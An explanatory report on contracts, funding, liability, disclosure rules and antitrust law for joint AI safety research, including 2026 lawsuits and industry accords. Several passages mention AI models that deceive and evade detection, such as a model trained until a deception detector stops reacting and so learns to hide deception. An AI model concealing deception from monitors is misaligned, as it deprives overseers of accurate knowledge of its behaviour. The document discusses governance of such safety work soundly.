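| Member-only, with three developers | The members | Members up to £2.4 million, public funders the rest | After the members' head start | It keeps old results but gets no new ones |
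| Company-owned | The developer and its customers | Developer | Only with the developer's consent | It takes all the results; the others keep their background |

Public-domain terms closely resemble the negotiated agreement, except that they would also release the staged tests and the trained detector. Anyone could then train a model to pass the tests, and the developer might refuse to let the project use its best model. The NIST consortium avoids some of this problem by letting members keep what they bring, but that would not protect the sensitive material here, which the partners make together.

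Member-only terms raise more private money, because a company that doesn't pay gets nothing. The three members would contribute up to £2.4 million, leaving £600,000 for the public to pay. But the other two developers' models would go without the detector. If all five joined, they could cover the whole £3 million, though each would still be tempted to let the others pay.

If the developer owns the tool, it pays £3 million for something worth £1 million to itself, so it has to earn £2 million from its four rivals. It could charge all four £500,000 each, or three of them about £670,000 each. With only two customers it would lose money, since neither would pay more than £700,000. The public would pay nothing, but the project would depend on rivals agreeing to buy a safety tool from a competitor.

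### Free licences or exclusive rights

The case for licensing safety technology free to rivals is that letting another company use a finished method costs almost nothing, and the public is safer if more models have it. In the example, any fee above £700,000 would deter a rival from using a detector that costs only £300,000 to adapt. Free use also makes independent checking easier, because researchers can study the method without needing permission from a company that would prefer not to hear about the method's faults. Where taxpayers have already paid for most of the work, charging them again through higher prices is hard to defend.

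The argument for exclusive rights is that they give companies a reason to fund the work. A company that can't keep any advantage may send its second-best engineers or not take part. An owner also has a reason to maintain the tool, whereas a free detector that nobody updates will stop working as models change. A small company whose only product is the detector would have nothing to sell if the detector were free, unlike the drug companies that funded free compounds like JQ1.

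An owner can also set conditions on use. A developer could misuse the detector by training its model until the detector stopped reacting, which might teach the model to hide its deception better. Even a licence with no fee could forbid this and require users to report failures and share improvements. No one can set such conditions on something in the public domain. Given the doubts about copyright, the conditions would need a signed contract, and they would work best for material that the owner still keeps secret, such as the staged tests.

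The arguments for free licensing are stronger for safeguards against severe harm, especially if public money paid for much of the work. One partner could still own the safeguard, provided the contract obliges it to license every developer that accepts the conditions. The partners can't rely on the American government's power to force a licence, because that power covers inventions and wouldn't release a secret test set or a classifier's weights.

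Exclusive rights make more sense for tools that customers would buy to protect themselves, such as a bank's fraud filter. The Lambert guidance suggests a useful compromise in which the company has exclusive rights for some years, after which both it and the university can exploit the results. In AI, the exclusive period would have to be much shorter than for a drug, perhaps six months or a year, or the tool would be obsolete before anyone else could use it.

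## Who bears the risks

Partners in safety research can lose money, secrets or each other's cooperation, and what they build or publish can harm other people. A contract that gives a developer ownership of a detector can also require the developer to pay when the detector fails. If the contract doesn't address a loss, whoever suffers the loss usually bears it, even if someone else could have prevented it more easily.

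### When the research fails

By default, each partner bears its own losses, and a sponsor can't demand a refund just because the results are disappointing. DOE (2019) sets similar terms in its standard CRADA, under which no party warrants the conditions of the research. The government's contribution is also "subject to available funding", so a company can lose its investment because of a budget cut even if the research is going well. Equipment belongs to whoever paid for it, but the government owns anything the two sides bought together, so a company that paid for half of a computing cluster wouldn't own any of it.

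Paying by milestones can reduce the loss from a failed project, whereas sharing the cost only divides it. Suppose a safeguard takes three stages to build, each costing £1 million, and there is a 50% chance that the first stage will show the idea doesn't work. A funder that pays everything in advance and can't recover it spends £3 million either way. If it pays stage by stage, it spends £1 million when the idea fails and £3 million when it works, or £2 million on average. But the university may have hired researchers for all three stages, so it takes on some of the risk the funder avoided. The funder can take that risk back by agreeing to cover salaries for a few months after a failed stage.

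If a milestone payment depends on delivering "a working detector", the university has a reason to choose an easy problem or to call a weak detector a success. It would be better to pay for a report on whether the method detects deception in three models, because the researchers would earn the same if they reported that it failed. A false claim of success is especially harmful in safety work because a developer may rely on it.

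Matching protects one funder if another doesn't pay. For example, the government might release each pound only after a company has contributed one. In one European supercomputing partnership, private members had provided about 4% of what they promised. Strict matching would have protected taxpayers there but left the researchers with very little money.

### When secrets leak

The owner of a leaked secret bears most of the loss. The owner can sue a partner that broke a promise of confidentiality, but has to prove who leaked the secret, and winning damages doesn't make the information secret again.

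Many contracts make the recipient responsible only for information the owner has labelled confidential, and require the owner to confirm in writing anything it revealed in conversation. An engineer who describes a weakness in a safeguard during a call and never follows up may leave that information unprotected. Companies can also face this risk before they sign a contract. NIST tells organisations that want to join its AI consortium to leave proprietary information out of their letters of interest, because it won't treat anything in them as proprietary. A start-up that described its unpublished filter in such a letter would have no promise that NIST would keep it confidential.

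A need-to-know rule limits the damage from leaks by restricting who sees each secret. The NIST consortium's requirement to name every participant is a nuisance for universities, but a similar list of the people with access to each secret would show who could have leaked it. Classified work needs stricter rules, and according to PolicyRisk, NIST planned to settle these only after the consortium's launch. Members therefore joined without knowing how much security they would have to pay for to do such work.

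Freedom of information law can override a promise of secrecy, so a contract with a public body can't completely remove the risk of disclosure. In the United States, companies can still reduce this risk by marking information as confidential. Under a 1987 executive order, a federal agency normally has to warn a company before releasing information the company has marked. The company can then object, and go to court if the agency disagrees.

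A company may also worry that a regulator will use what it shares against it. On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced plans to make frontier AI companies report incidents quickly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement doesn't address limits on how the authorities may use those reports. But a government review released the same day, after OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian health website, recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Such protections would require legislation, because a university can't promise a developer that a regulator will never demand the university's records.

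### When a safeguard misses an attack

Suppose a developer and a public laboratory build a classifier to detect biological misuse. It misses a dangerous conversation, and the resulting attack causes $500 million of damage. The attacker almost certainly can't pay, so the victims bear the loss unless they win a lawsuit against someone else.

The developer is the obvious party to sue because it ran the model, but the victims might also sue the laboratory that helped design the classifier. They could easily lose both cases. In an ordinary negligence claim, they would have to show that the defendant was careless and that reasonable care would have prevented the attack. The defendant would answer that no classifier catches everything and that a criminal caused the harm.

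The contract can't stop the victims from suing, but it can determine which partner ultimately pays. NIST's original consortium contract puts most of the risk on the member. The member indemnifies the government (promises to cover its losses from certain claims), and property comes without a warranty. If the victims won $20 million from the government in a claim the indemnity covered, the member would have to reimburse the government. If the member had relied on a faulty set of test questions from NIST, the lack of a warranty would make it hard for the member to recover its own losses.

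This arrangement makes sense because the developer decides whether to release the model and how much traffic the classifier examines, and it earns money from the product. Federal agencies also generally can't make open-ended promises to pay someone else's losses, so a mutual indemnity would be hard to arrange.

The arrangement is less fair when the mistake is in secret information supplied by the government. If the list of indicators behind Anthropic's nuclear classifier had omitted an important sign, a full indemnity would have made the company responsible for an error it couldn't see. (The terms of that project are unpublished, so they may include no such clause.) A better contract would exclude from the indemnity any losses caused by information that the company had to take on trust. The company would still bear its own losses, but it wouldn't have to pay the government's.

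Universities are in a weaker position than developers because they bear risk without earning anything from the product. Many American state universities also can't legally promise an indemnity, so a standard contract may need an exception for them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses a different rule when it gives researchers access to sensitive data. Under a clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Non-Endorsement, Indemnification*, no party indemnifies another and each bears the losses from its own activities, with an exception for NIH as a government agency. This rule suits data that researchers use separately but works less well for a classifier, because one partner may have written the indicators and another the code, and both may have missed the same attack.

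An indemnity is worth only what the company that gives it can pay. A start-up with $5 million can promise to cover a $500 million claim, but without insurance it could pay at most 1% of it. Partners can require a set amount of insurance and cap each side's liability at that level, but any loss above the cap then falls on the victims.

### Limited liability for anti-terrorism technology

After the attacks of September 2001, American companies worried that one lawsuit over a failed bomb detector could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act of 2002, which limits the liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism technology. The Department of Homeland Security examines a product and decides how much insurance the seller must carry. If a terrorist attack leads to lawsuits over the product, the seller's liability can't exceed that amount, and the victims can't win punitive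 damages. A higher level of approval gives the seller a defence that victims can usually overcome only by showing that the seller acted fraudulently or with wilful misconduct when applying for approval.

If a seller must carry $100 million of insurance and its product's failure causes $500 million of damage, the victims could recover at most a fifth of their losses from the seller. Congress accepted this because there might otherwise have been no product. The same reasoning could apply to a university or small company that won't work on biological safeguards for fear of being sued. It is weaker for a large developer, which needs safeguards to sell its models and can afford insurance.

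The Act covers information technology, and the department has approved cybersecurity products, so a classifier designed to detect terrorists seeking weapons might already qualify. But the Act would be an awkward fit for three reasons. Its protection applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that the attack was an act of terrorism, so it wouldn't cover fraud, suicide or an accident caused by an AI agent. An approval usually lasts five to eight years but can end early if the seller significantly changes the product, and developers change classifiers often. The Act was also written for sellers, whereas a developer's safeguard is usually part of its own model.

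No prominent proposal seems to give makers of AI safety tools the same protection. The closest idea is in an early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, which would have given model developers a defence against some injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified their model. A law for safeguards could be narrower, protecting research institutions that help build a safeguard and publish its known weaknesses. The developer that sells the model would remain fully liable, so victims would still have someone to sue and the developer would still have a reason to improve the model.

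### When a finding would help attackers

The public bears most of the risk if researchers publish a working attack too early or too late. Waiting too long is risky because attackers may find the same weakness while users wrongly believe they are safe. A contract can specify in advance who decides when to publish and by when they must decide, though it can't remove the danger.

In software security, the CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has long published vulnerabilities, normally 45 days after it receives the first report, whether or not the company responsible has fixed them. It can publish earlier or later in unusual circumstances, such as when attackers are already using the flaw.

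This policy would suit a jailbreak that a developer can fix. The researchers could tell the developer on day 1 and publish on day 45, and the developer would know that a request for more time might be refused. OpenAI fixed the flaw in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, so 45 days is often generous. It might be too short for a weakness that requires training a new model to fix.

A deadline doesn't work for a finding that will stay dangerous, such as that a widely copied open model gives useful help with making a toxin. For these findings, the partners need a rule about which details to publish. They could report that the model is dangerous, how they tested it and roughly how much it helped, but share the questions and answers only with people who need them for defence. Souly and colleagues did a milder version of this when they published their result on poisoned training data but withheld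 the code and data.

The partners will sometimes disagree about what is too dangerous to publish. A developer has a reason to call an embarrassing result dangerous, and a researcher may underestimate the danger of a result that would advance their career. A small panel of security experts employed by neither side could settle these disagreements within two weeks. The panel should be able to remove details but not change the conclusion.

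The contract should also let the researchers warn other developers. A universal jailbreak found in one company's model may work on its rivals' models, and a confidentiality clause that stops the researchers from disclosing it would leave those companies' users exposed. The researchers could share the attack without saying whose model they tested.

### When a partner leaves

When a partner withdraws, the others by default lose its future contributions. Under a contract used by NIST's cybersecurity centre, as in the AI consortium, either side can leave on 30 days' notice. NIST can also end the agreement immediately if a foreign company or government takes control of the partner. A small safety company could therefore lose its place on the day it is sold to an overseas buyer, even in the middle of a test.

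Returning lent equipment is usually straightforward. Under NIST's general CRADA template (2018), it goes back at the lender's expense and risk, so a company that lent a laboratory ten servers would pay for transport and any damage on the way. But if those servers held the only copy of a model that the laboratory was studying, the laboratory would lose far more than the servers were worth.

People are harder to replace than equipment. When a project ends, engineers on loan return to their employer, and researchers the university hired for the project may lose their jobs. Lambert terms cover some of the salary costs but not the loss of knowledge that nobody wrote down. The contract can require departing staff to document the code and answer questions during a handover period.

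Safeguards already in use need updates as well as documentation, because attackers keep adapting. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests when a partner leaves, and that this rate falls by two percentage points a month without the partner's updates. After a year, the classifier catches only 71%. Permission to keep running a safeguard can therefore become less useful over time than continued help with maintaining it. If the departing partner had to provide updates for six months, the others could train a replacement team while the classifier still worked well.

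Partners can also leave the source code and training data with a neutral third party, which hands them over if the owner stops maintaining the safeguard. This arrangement, called escrow, protects users if a small company goes bankrupt. But the material could also be stolen from the third party, so escrow suits a detector of AI-generated images better than one trained on questions about pathogens.

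SEMATECH's two-year notice rule protected the laboratory's budget well. But two years is a long time for an AI developer whose products change every few months, and a strict rule might discourage companies from joining. Six months' notice before withdrawing money or staff would be more practical.

### How competition law treats joint research

Customers or the government can also sue developers under competition law for working together. The main American law on such cooperation, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, is fairly friendly to research. Congress passed it in 1984, three years before the chip makers set up SEMATECH, and later extended it to joint production.

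Under the Act, courts must judge joint research by its actual effects on competition, including any benefits, whereas they condemn some other agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any harm. A successful plaintiff in an American antitrust case can normally recover three times its losses, but only the losses themselves (plus interest and legal costs) if the research partners notified the government within 90 days of signing their agreement. If a court put customers' losses at $40 million, notification would reduce the damages from $120 million to $40 million. A drawback of notifying is that the government publishes the partners' names and the general aim of their work.

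The Act protects only conduct that the joint research requires. It doesn't cover partners that exchange unnecessary information about prices or costs. It also generally doesn't cover partners that restrict one another's other research, unless the restriction is reasonably necessary to protect secrets they have shared. The Act could therefore cover five developers building a detector of deceptive behaviour together, but not an agreement that each will train its next model more slowly.

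The table applies these rules to some agreements that rival developers might make. The answers are inferences from the Act and from general antitrust principles, and a court could disagree.

| Agreement | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| Build a detector together and share it | Low, especially if the partners notify the government |
| Tell one another about newly found jailbreaks | Low, if they don't also discuss prices or release dates |
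| Write a common safety test that each company can choose to use | Fairly low, if other developers can take part on fair terms |
| Promise not to release any model that fails the test | Uncertain, because a very hard test could delay everyone |
| Train or release models more slowly | High, and outside the Act's protection |

A promise not to release models that fail a safety test is the difficult case. A rule against releasing models that help people make weapons is plainly about safety, but if no developer could pass the test for six months, customers would face the same delay as under an agreement to slow down. The developers would face less legal risk if an independent institute designed the test and each company decided alone how to respond to its results.

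### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

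*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes the plaintiffs' evidence. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. The plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination back to July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That statement asked the government to support a global effort, which weakens it as evidence of a private deal.

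The plaintiffs have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Four executives who praise the same idea in public may only share an opinion. It would be more damaging if they had agreed on how much to slow down or had delayed products together. But rivals can make an illegal agreement without signing anything, and an open invitation followed by three quick acceptances looks worse than four companies independently becoming cautious.

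If there was an agreement, good intentions may not make it legal. The plaintiffs argue that rivals may not decide among themselves that "competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1978, when it held that an association of engineers couldn't justify its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would lead to cheap engineering and endanger the public. The developers could reply that a slower release makes their product safer, and therefore better, but they would still have to explain why each company couldn't have slowed down alone.

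Amodei answers that a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't. This is a serious argument, and the same problem leads companies to spend too little on shared safeguards. But it supports a law better than it supports a private agreement. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down alone, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

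Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty and suggested that the government issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Altman's reply that the companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to start giving the public confidence in their safety. He is right about joint research and voluntary tests, but relying on his reply for agreements on the pace of development would be much riskier.

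The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have since emphasised what each company did separately. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November both leaders called for tighter rules and pointed to their own companies' decisions to pause the testing and release of models that didn't meet their standards. The plaintiffs say they don't object to decisions of that kind.

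### The White House accord

Eleven days after the lawsuit, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company accepted four voluntary commitments, none of which requires cooperating with a rival: to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team oversee those controls, let an outside party assess them, and have an independent committee of the board receive the reports.

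The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. These meetings are the most important detail for competition law, and *AISN #83* suggests that they could in effect be the waiver Amodei wanted.

The accord probably gives the companies only limited legal protection. The White House can't change a statute by publishing a voluntary accord, and even if the Justice Department decided not to sue over the meetings, customers still could. The accord would help the companies argue that they met for a legitimate purpose and with the government's knowledge, but it would help less if they used the meetings to compare release dates. It also commits every company to developing its own technology safely, which makes it harder to argue that the government approved a joint slowdown.

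The accord leaves open turning its commitments into law, but by late November that hadn't happened. Tam notes in *United States* that members of both parties in Congress had proposed compulsory audits, incident reports and tests before release, but none had become law. A legal duty would solve part of the antitrust problem, because a company that delays a model to comply with the law doesn't need an agreement with its rivals.

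### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want to create a permanent organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Accounts differ on whether it already exists, but the detailed ones all describe a plan. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with the other two companies on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. By the end of November there was no clear sign that it had opened.

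The companies' model is FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar independent regulator, which would examine models with help from the industry. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the three companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't get enough support within the administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

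Losing federal oversight matters legally as well as politically. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules, which gives much of FINRA's work some protection from antitrust claims. A private body run by three rivals without such supervision couldn't count on the same protection.

As 李 describes the plans, the new body would support outside testing before models are released, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and approve independent auditors. None of this requires the companies to agree on pace. But the body would also decide which models need an evaluation, and some people in the industry fear it could become a barrier to competitors, especially those that release open models. Meta and many open-model developers aren't expected to be in the first round of evaluations,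 though they could come under the standards later if their models become capable enough.

That fear has a precedent from the 1980s, when a maker of steel electrical conduit and its allies packed a standards meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential American electrical code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel company wasn't immune from an antitrust claim. If the three developers wrote a test that only their own kind of model could pass, they might face a similar claim.

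Since 2004 the National Cooperative Research and Production Act has also covered organisations that set standards, but only if they are open, balance different interests, work by consensus and let people appeal. The Act protects the organisation itself, not the companies that take part in it. The founders therefore have a legal reason, as well as a scientific one, to give universities, smaller developers and public institutes real votes. They hadn't settled the membership rules when the plan became public in September.

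They also hadn't decided whether the new body would test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members of the planning group doubted it had enough resources. If the new body mainly approved auditors, it would have little to do with joint development. If it paid universities and public institutes to build better tests with the developers, it could supply some of the money that the NIST consortium lacks, provided those partners could publish tests that the three founders fail.
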